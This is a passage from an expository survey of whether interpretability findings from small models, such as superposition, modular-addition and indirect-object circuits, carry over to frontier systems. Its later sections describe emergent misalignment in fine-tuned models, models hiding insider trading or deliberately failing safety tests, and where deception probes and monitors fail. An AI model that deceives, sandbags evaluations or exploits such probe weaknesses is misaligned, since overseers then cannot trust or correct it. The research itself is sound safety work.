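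*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai, points out that these sparsity figures all come from one model, and extends the measurement to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew from 270 million to 27 billion weights. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A percentage measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to follow the computation in a larger one. This does not refute the 90 per cent estimate, since each of those 286,000 neurons could have a single clear function. inneratom-ai plans to test that next.

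The model that Tigges and colleagues chose may also be a favourable case. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few groups of neurons. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition than others. Cammarata reports that mixture-of-experts models and other models look roughly similar. If the audits confirm this, it would count against the concern that the chosen model is a favourable case.

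Much of the dispute goes away if we separate the claim that models contain superposition from the claim that superposition makes neurons unreadable. Superposition means that there are more features than dimensions, and it can occur in a part of the model that has no neurons. In most transformers, each layer's neurons add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A single layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If most neurons have distinct functions, as Cammarata believes, their contributions to the stream cannot all be at right angles, so the stream must contain superposition. The new evidence counts against the second claim, so far for a handful of open models.

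Both claims matter to anyone who wants to monitor a frontier system. If each neuron represented a single feature, the developer could use the neurons as a list of things to check and would not need an autoencoder, whose features might not be real. But a monitor that reads a direction in the residual stream could still raise false alarms like those in the pentagon example.

### Adding on a clock face

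The second toy model is the small transformer that learned modular addition. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained it to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after division by 113. The algorithm they found is easier to follow on a clock face, with 12 in place of 113. For 9 plus 5, it works as follows:

1. The network places each number on a circle. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network represents these positions by their cosines and sines, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
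2. It adds the angles by multiplying these values together. The cosine of the combined angle is cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, which comes to 0.5. The sine is sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b, which comes to 0.87. Together they give a position of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the position it has found. The right answer, 2, scores 1.

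However, 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is close to the score for 2. With 113 positions on the circle, the runners-up would score 0.998. The network separates the answers more clearly by using several circles with different step sizes and adding the scores. On a second circle with 150 degrees to the hour, 9 is again at 270 degrees and 5 is at 30, so the sum is at 300 degrees, which is also the position of 2.

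| Possible answer | Score on first circle | Score on second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Using two circles increases the right answer's lead from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that used five. They traced the algorithm in its weights and activations, then tested it by removing circles from the network's calculations. Removing those five ruined its answers, while removing the rest did no harm.

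### A different route to the same answer

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained similar small networks on the same kind of problem. Some networks used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while others used a different one, the Pizza.

A Pizza network also puts the numbers on circles, but it averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies at 210 degrees from the centre. For every pair of numbers that adds up to 2, the halfway point lies on the same line through the centre, at either 30 or 210 degrees. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. The network can find the answer by identifying which line the point is on.

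This method has a weakness that the Clock does not. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, the halfway point is the centre, which is on every line. If they are nearly opposite, the signal is faint, and the network has to rely on its other circles.

The networks that used the two algorithms differed only in details such as width and how freely they could use attention. Small changes in these settings could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used both at once. So even similar networks can reach the same answers by different methods, which could not be established by comparing people with networks.

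In reply, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the two are versions of a single algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. A prime such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors this way, but each circle can still narrow the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it. Only the right answer belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks with several layers.

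Their result supports a narrow form of the universality hypothesis, for one task and at one level of description. Whether that level is appropriate depends on the claim. McCracken and colleagues' theory covers both Clock and Pizza, so someone can estimate roughly how many circles a network needs without knowing which of the two it uses. But predicting which sums the network is likely to get wrong requires knowing which one it uses, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

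### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

A toy model can prove that a mechanism is possible. The pentagon shows that two dimensions can hold more than two features, and the Pizza networks show that similar networks can reach the same answers with different algorithms. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, however small the network, so sceptics can use toy models to challenge safety arguments. If a developer said that its system must refuse by the same mechanism as a small model because both refuse the same requests, a sceptic could fairly cite the Pizza networks in reply.

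A toy model cannot prove that a given large model uses the same mechanism. The "capable of causing" testimony in Turpin left the same gap. If researchers trained a toy model that refused dangerous requests through eight components, they would know that a network can refuse this way, but not whether a frontier system does. Training more toy models of the same kind would not answer that question.

Language models learn from text instead of a table of sums, they have many more layers than the addition networks, and most of the sums they process do not wrap around like hours on a clock. So a claim that they add using circles needs evidence from the language models themselves.

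In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three open models with between six and eight billion weights. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. As the number grows, the point moves along the helix and around several circles, one of which repeats every ten. When the researchers replaced activations with the values that the helix implied, the models kept much of their ability to add. The researchers concluded that the models use a form of the Clock algorithm, though they could not isolate the exact steps that combine two helices into one.

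Here researchers learned from the toy model what to look for, and the experiments on the larger models provided the bridging evidence. The result still covers only those models and mostly small sums. None of those models is a frontier system, although Anthropic has separately used diagrams called attribution graphs to trace how one of its Claude models adds.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows how the toy model could also mislead. It examines how Llama handles months, weekdays and hours, which wrap around. A network like the one Nanda and colleagues studied would find the month five months after September by going round a circle of twelve, and anyone relying on that model would have looked for such a circle in Llama. Llama instead uses its ordinary base-10 addition, in which 9 plus 5 makes 14, and then has to get from 14 to February. Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in a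 single layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's total. When the researchers switched off all the layer's other neurons, performance on addition fell only from 95 to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fire periodically as the sum increases, much as one would expect from the toy model, and their patterns are similar for months, weekdays and hours.

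## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: from one circuit to other models

The toy addition networks had learned only to add. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how a real language model, GPT-2 small, handles one piece of grammar. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small was already three years old, and with 124 million weights it is now only of historical interest, but the circuit they found became a standard test case. Many researchers have since looked for it in other models, so there is more evidence than usual about how far it carries over.

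### How the model picks "Mary"

A person could solve the task by listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does something similar. They generated sentences from 15 templates and compared the model's scores, called logits, for the two names. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name had the higher score in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences.

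To find the attention heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record what every head computes.
2. Do the same for a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence has no single right answer.
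3. Run the original sentence again, but replace what one head sends directly to the output with what it sent in step 2. Hold the other heads at their values from step 1.
4. Measure how far the right name's lead falls. A large fall means that the head contributes directly to the answer.

The first round picked out three heads in the last few layers. On average they gave 59 per cent of their attention to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whichever name they attend to. The researchers then repeated the procedure to find the heads that influence those three, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

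| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to signal, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
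| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" if the regular name movers are off |

Researchers already knew about induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Harry Potter and reaches "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. It relies on a previous token head, which has stored at "Potter" that the word before it was "Harry". In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads instead help locate the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. So knowing what a head usually does isn't enough to know what it does in a particular task.

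### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by switching off every head outside it, replacing each head's output with an average. The right name's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. The right name was then about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, down from 35.

This figure makes the explanation look more complete than it is. The researchers left the model's layers of neurons running throughout, and the model could not do the task at all without the ones after the first layer. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit did, so a high score does not prove that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

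When the researchers switched off all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over. In a stricter test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit were complete, the lead should have fallen by similar amounts in both. For most choices of heads it did, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads where the results differed by 3.09, nearly the whole of the original lead, so the model evidently had other ways of finding the name.

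Even within GPT-2 small, the circuit is a good but partial account of how the model identifies indirect objects. Wang and colleagues compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where detailed findings about one species can be useful for understanding others. As with studies of rats and mice, the circuit's usefulness for understanding other models depends on which findings carry over.

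### Other prompts

The first extension tests the same model on different sentences. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that relies on detecting repeated names should make more mistakes if both names repeat. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away, so that Mary's name also appeared twice. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent.

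The circuit therefore predicted a weakness that the researchers had not seen in the original data. But if the model used only the three-step procedure, it would cross out both names and have no answer. It still got more than three-quarters of these passages right, so it must be using something else as well. Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested further variants of the prompt and, according to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), found that the model reused the circuit with additional connections feeding into it. The 2026 paper warns against assuming either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it will fail there.

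Later results are mixed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small and a Pythia model of similar size, and finds that the circuits group by prompt format. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) goes further and finds, in each of the three models it examines, pairs of variants of the indirect-object task where the circuit found on either variant fails to explain the model's behaviour on the other.

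Some of this variation comes from the search methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automated search three times on different samples, using five kinds of input and five Pythia models. About nine in ten of the connections found for only one kind of input turned up in just one of the three searches. The connections common to all five kinds were much more stable. With those connections alone, the models gave the right answer 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability they gave it with the full circuits. This suggests that different-looking circuits can have a common core. However, the share of core connections that turned up in all three searches fell steadily with model size, from 82 per cent in the smallest model (70 million weights) to 57 per cent in the largest (1.4 billion). Anyone extending the result to a much larger model would have to explain why that trend should stop.

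### Another task and a larger GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, and found every class of head that Wang and colleagues had described.

One class of heads, the negative name movers, behaves differently in the two models, though. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names and reduce the right name's lead, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident. GPT-2 medium has one active negative head, which attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. It contributes more to the right answer than any other head. Someone who relied on the account of the smaller model would expect switching this head off to improve the answers, but it would make them worse.

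Merullo and colleagues also tried a different task, in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for at least one task, 25 (78 per cent) were important for both. For the colour task, the model used three heads called content gatherers, which pass on which object the question is about, and did not use the three S-inhibition heads or the negative head.

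Circuits do not always overlap like this. The researchers point out that a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one shares almost nothing with the indirect-object circuit.

GPT-2 medium got only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right. It always answered with one of the three colours listed, so guessing would have scored 33 per cent. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three S-inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. Because this intervention in effect marked which colours were wrong, the higher accuracy is less informative than the change in the name movers, which the researchers had not touched. Those heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. This is good evidence that the two groups of heads work together in the same way in both tasks, at least in this model.

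### Other sizes and stages of training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of the circuit so far in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of open models, each saved at 154 points in training. For each step of the circuit, they measured what share of the effect came from the kinds of head that Wang and colleagues had identified. In models with between 160 million and 2.8 billion weights, the share was above 70 per cent for the final step and generally above 50 per cent for the others. These shares stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed.

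The particular heads involved changed during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model's performance hardly changed. A developer who monitored only that head would have lost track of the mechanism without any outward sign.

The circuits also differed between models. The 160-million-weight model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components. Heads that lower the scores of names helped the Pythia models find the right answer, as they did in GPT-2 medium but not in GPT-2 small.

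Tigges and colleagues conclude that studying small models can sometimes tell us about larger ones. They note that all the models came from one family and learned from the same data, and that the tasks were simple enough for small models. They think harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, may well give different results. They also left the two largest Pythia models out of the circuit analysis because analyzing them would have taken too much computing power.

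*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares the original GPT-2 small with five versions that Stanford researchers trained from different random seeds, which set the numbers a model starts from. It looks for the smallest set of heads that meets a strict threshold on the indirect-object task, and finds four heads in the original and two or three in each retrained version. The retrained versions also calculate attention slightly differently from the original, so the seed may not be the reason they need fewer heads.

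### Chinchilla and multiple-choice questions

All of these models are small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and 5,120 attention heads. They examined how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the matching letter, and did not look for the indirect-object circuit.

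Studying smaller models would not have helped, because they couldn't do the task. When required to answer with the letter of an option, versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion weights scored 25 and 26 per cent on a standard four-option test, about the same as guessing. The 70-billion version scored 68 per cent. If only large models have an ability, researchers can't find a circuit for it in a small model and carry that finding over to a large one.

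The methods did carry over to Chinchilla. Using techniques similar to those of Wang and colleagues, Lieberum and colleagues found 32 heads and 13 layers of neurons that together accounted for most of the model's performance on six topics where it did well. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output. The researchers suspected that these heads identified an item by its position in the list, such as second, and tested this by changing the labels. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, their account still explained between a third and a half of the effect. When they used numbers, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla also did the task badly.

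Developers can therefore use these methods on a large model, but their explanation of what they find may hold only for the inputs they studied. The result is sometimes cited as evidence that circuit analysis scales, which is fair if that means the methods scale. But it is not evidence of whether Chinchilla identifies indirect objects the way GPT-2 small does. The two model families do have one suggestive resemblance, in that Merullo and colleagues named their content gatherers after heads that do a similar job in Chinchilla.

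### What "the same circuit" means

Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar training produces the same circuits, in a 2020 essay on image-recognition networks. They wrote that if the strongest form were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new network. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one and hope that these stopped changing every year. There are also possibilities in between.

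The results on the indirect-object circuit suggest something in between, but exactly where depends on how we define "the same circuit". The definition can't require the same numbered heads, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason for the sixth head of layer nine to do the same job in two models.

The cognitive scientist who reviewed Steel's book on extrapolation has proposed a more careful answer. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which circuits can correspond:

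- Function: components in both models do the same job, such as copying the remaining name.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the model.
- Development: they appear after a similar amount of training.
- Relation: they connect to other components in the same way, as induction heads do to previous token heads.
- Configuration: they correspond to similar geometric patterns in the weights or activations.

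Trott considers function the only strictly necessary kind of correspondence. The others can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same, or describe how they differ. Induction heads are the most promising candidates for a general mechanism, because researchers have found the first four kinds of correspondence across models. It probably helps that what these heads do is closely tied to predicting the next token, which language models are trained to do.

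On this view, the indirect-object circuit in Pythia corresponds to the original fairly well in function and in the relations between its parts. The negative heads correspond less well, because they have the same basic action but the opposite effect on the answer.

### Trott's experiment

To see which correspondences hold in an easy case, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token. The models were Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds each. At 16 points in training, Trott ran them on sentences from ten English stories and gave each head a score:

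R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention at token i that goes to the previous token. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1.

In models of every size, high-scoring heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

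The heads' positions were much less regular. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring heads were in layer 3 for some random seeds and layer 4 for others, although nothing else differed between the runs. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

Several other studies have similarly found that some features recur across models while others vary. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies how the smallest Pythia model handles ambiguous words, reports that models trained from different seeds learn on much the same schedule but have their key heads in different layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code models and finds that they have circuits for the same concepts, but at different depths. A comparison of only two models cannot show whether this difference is due to their data, their design or chance. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025)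 describes an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of small models trained from four seeds. It also reports differences in detail but does not investigate them.

Tigges and colleagues suggest one possible reason why the Pythia models learned tasks at similar points: they all learned from the same data, so they met common patterns equally often. Developers of frontier systems use other data, so the timing may not carry over to their models. Timing is also the least important correspondence for a safety claim about a finished system, because a monitor has to find the mechanism wherever it is, regardless of when it formed.

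### Objections to looking for general rules

Trott answers several objections, including that interpretability researchers may only want to describe individual models and so need not worry about generalising. He replies that many of them say they are looking for universal circuits. Whatever researchers intend, anyone who uses findings from a small model to support a claim about a large one is generalising, and has to justify it.

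Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in each new model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott thinks a theory would still help to organise the results and describe how models differ. For safety claims, the objection is stronger than he allows. A developer that can examine its own system directly should do so rather than rely on findings from GPT-2 small. But outsiders usually can't examine the system, and even the developer benefits from knowing what to look for.

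A third objection is that the experiment is too easy because it concerns very simple heads in very similar models. Trott agrees and says this was intentional, because if nothing carried over in this case, there would be little hope for harder ones. The success is therefore encouraging, but only as a first step. He also concedes that most developers do not release versions of their models trained from different seeds, which makes the question hard to study but no less important.

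The most serious limit of Trott's experiment, which he acknowledges, is that it measured where heads direct their attention but did not test whether they affect the model's predictions. This matters because heads with a familiar attention pattern can do an unfamiliar job, as the induction heads in GPT-2 small do. Trott's results therefore show when and where an attention pattern appears, but provide little evidence about function, the one correspondence he considers necessary.

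### Does a frontier system use this circuit?

Wang and colleagues studied 26 heads in GPT-2 small, on sentences from 15 templates. A claim that a frontier system identifies indirect objects with the circuit they found could mean that the system has heads of the same kinds, that these heads produce most of its right answers, or that it has no other important way of identifying indirect objects. The third claim would be hard to defend, since it was not true of GPT-2 small.

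The frontier system's much larger size matters because circuits in Pythia grew with the model and their shared core became less stable. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which extends the indirect-object task to two families of models, cites earlier work reporting that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate. Design may matter too. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that three types of model with about a billion weights use different circuits for the same tasks. It argues that if this holds at 70 billion weights and above, findings about a Llama model of that size would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4. Assuming that it holds would also be an extrapolation from small models to large ones, and would need bridging evidence as much as a claim that circuits do carry over.

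The bridging evidence best supports the claim that the system has heads of the same kinds. Researchers have found them in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Recent tests have mostly used other small models, although *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* includes Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights. None of these studies examined a frontier system, and Sharkey and colleagues list work on a broader range of models among the field's open problems. The existing results make it reasonable to expect something like name movers in a frontier system. Its developer could test for them by finding the heads that, at the end of the sentence, copy the name, and then checking whether switching them off changes the answer. This would not require tracing the whole circuit, so the extrapolator's circle is no obstacle.

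An outsider could test the frontier system on the passages in which both names repeat. If it often chose the wrong name, that would suggest a similar weakness, though not necessarily the same mechanism. If it made no mistakes, it might have a different circuit, or the same one with better backup.

This is a favourable case for carrying a finding over to other models, because the task has one right answer and even small models can do it. Developers mostly teach models to refuse dangerous requests after the initial training on text, and Tigges and colleagues did not study any models trained beyond that initial stage.

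## Misalignment and deception directions: from open models to frontier systems

After a model's initial training on text, developers shape its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves on tasks very different from those examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. When they asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated topics, it sometimes produced answers that praised dictators, recommended crimes or supported enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

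*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20 per cent of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6 per cent of answers to 48 that they fixed in advance. Most of the misbehaviour disappeared when the requests said the code was for a security course, although the code had the same flaws, so the apparent motive behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

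*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that such a model can still refuse openly harmful requests. A developer who monitored only the refusal mechanism, as in the invented safety report, could miss the problem.

### From GPT-4o down to Qwen

In this case the finding about a large closed model came first. Outsiders could pay to fine-tune GPT-4o but could not see its activations, so they recreated the behaviour in open models to find out how it works. Turner and colleagues did this with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results. The effect occurred in models with as few as half a billion weights, and a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining coherent 99 per cent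 of the time. A rank-1 adapter, which is a correction to one weight matrix fully specified by two lists of numbers, could be enough to produce the effect.

Soligo and colleagues then looked for the cause in similar Qwen models. They averaged the activations during misaligned answers and subtracted the average during aligned ones, which gave them a direction, v. Adding v to the activations of the original model made it misaligned. They also removed v from models that were already misaligned, which amounts to this:

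h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the model's activations at some point, v is a direction of length 1, and h · v measures how far h extends along v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing v from h leaves (0, 4). Removing the direction made many different misaligned versions of the model behave better.

These versions, though, are all fine-tuned copies of one model. They start from the same weights, so a direction in one copy usually represents something similar in another. That similarity gives little reason to expect the same direction in a model fine-tuned from a different base model.

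Nadaf found that much of the structure exists before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed those directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing those directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so it may have prevented most of the learning.

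Nadaf also reports a result that makes Qwen a questionable guide to GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of Qwen's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the security-course version. That change of motive had removed most of the effect in GPT-4o, but in Qwen it increased misalignment, if anything. Although the misbehaviour looks similar in the two models, they differ on the comparison that made the original finding striking.

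### Persona features in GPT-4o

Researchers at OpenAI could look inside GPT-4o directly. Wang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of the model.
2. They gave GPT-4o 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked out 1,000 features whose average activation had risen sharply.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. Subtracting these directions from misaligned models reduced the misalignment.
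4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature, named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's rules by having it play a role. Among the models examined, the rise in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the others. Its activation rose even when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

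Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its initial training text. Becoming more like a villain is an easy way to get better at giving bad advice, and villains also do other bad things.

This adds a good deal to the Qwen results, because in both cases fine-tuning strengthens something that corresponds to a direction, and researchers can increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adding or subtracting that direction. It is reasonable to call this the same kind of mechanism, but nobody has shown that it is the same direction. The two teams used different methods to find their directions, in models with different coordinates, and did not try to match them. The OpenAI team also found several features with different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm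 features did produce factual errors.

A developer could therefore cite both studies as a reason to search its own system for persona features, but it could not assume that a monitor based on the Qwen direction would work there.

The best independent replication is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), which applied OpenAI's approach to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up a feature that the paper describes as similar to the toxic persona produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, more than fine-tuning had. Turning up 50 random features in each model had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any sufficiently strong push would produce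 misaligned answers.

This narrows the gap, because a mechanism that appears in four families is more likely to appear in a fifth. But the similarity is limited, since only one in five of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked as promising caused misalignment, and those that caused it most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably undo it. A developer who found a feature that produces misalignment could not assume that suppressing it would remove the misalignment.

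GPT-4o was a frontier system when OpenAI's team studied it, but newer models have since overtaken it. The team also acknowledges that this was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it at will, and were comparing a model before and after brief training. A system that became misaligned gradually, over months of varied training, might not have a single prominent persona feature, and none of the replications tests that.

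### One figure about deception, three claims

Probes for deception raise the same problem, with more quantitative evidence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known one in 2025 on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same statement as its reply in both cases, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They ignore the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. The probe learns to tell from the remaining activations which instruction the model received.

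The probe did well in more realistic situations, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately failing a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that its AUROC scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a threshold intended to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones.

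Suppose the developer in the invented safety report writes that its frontier system is safe to deploy because "deception probes catch 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms". The sentence could rest on any of three claims.

| Claim | What the researchers studied | What the developer asserts | Difference most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe transfers | A probe built on Llama from instructions to be honest or deceptive | The same steps produce a good probe for the frontier system | The kind of lie |
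| The trained probe transfers | That probe, reading Llama's activations | The same probe can read the frontier system's activations | The two models' coordinates, and when each of them lies |
| The error rate transfers | Alarms on one collection of harmless chats | About 1 per cent of the system's honest conversations will set off the probe | The conversations |

The remaining question, what evidence connects the two systems, has a different answer for each claim.

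### Repeating the recipe

A difference in size seems to be the recipe's least serious problem. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built probes to spot arguments for wrong answers in Qwen models of several sizes. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion weights, but were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on those with 7 billion or more. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute followed Goldowsky-Dill's recipe on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. When they instructed the models to lie, the probes tended to work better on more capable models. This trend supports extrapolating to still larger systems.

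The kind of lie matters more. Cooney and colleagues also trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They checked that the belief showed up in the models' written reasoning. They built a new probe for each model, but balanced accuracy still fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The probe also did badly when they instructed the model to keep the secret about the user instead of training it to. This suggests that the style of lie was as much of a problem as how the model came to tell it.

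Natarajan and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, the original recipe averaged 0.689. On one set, in which the model was pressured to misstate facts it knew, the recipe scored 0.374, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive. Probes trained on examples from the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information needed to tell the answers apart was generally present. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in how well probes worked, and for 71.0 per cent when the researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The finding that the recipe is fragile therefore did carry over from one model to another.

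*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports the same weakness in detectors tested on Liars' Bench, a collection of several types of lie. The detectors often failed on previously unseen types, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie.

A perfect score during development is little evidence that a probe tracks truth. In the development examples for *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the model always followed its instructions, so a probe for truth and a probe for the instructed answer would score the same. One pair of probes scored perfectly on held-out examples of this kind, but on trials that could tell the two kinds of probe apart, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

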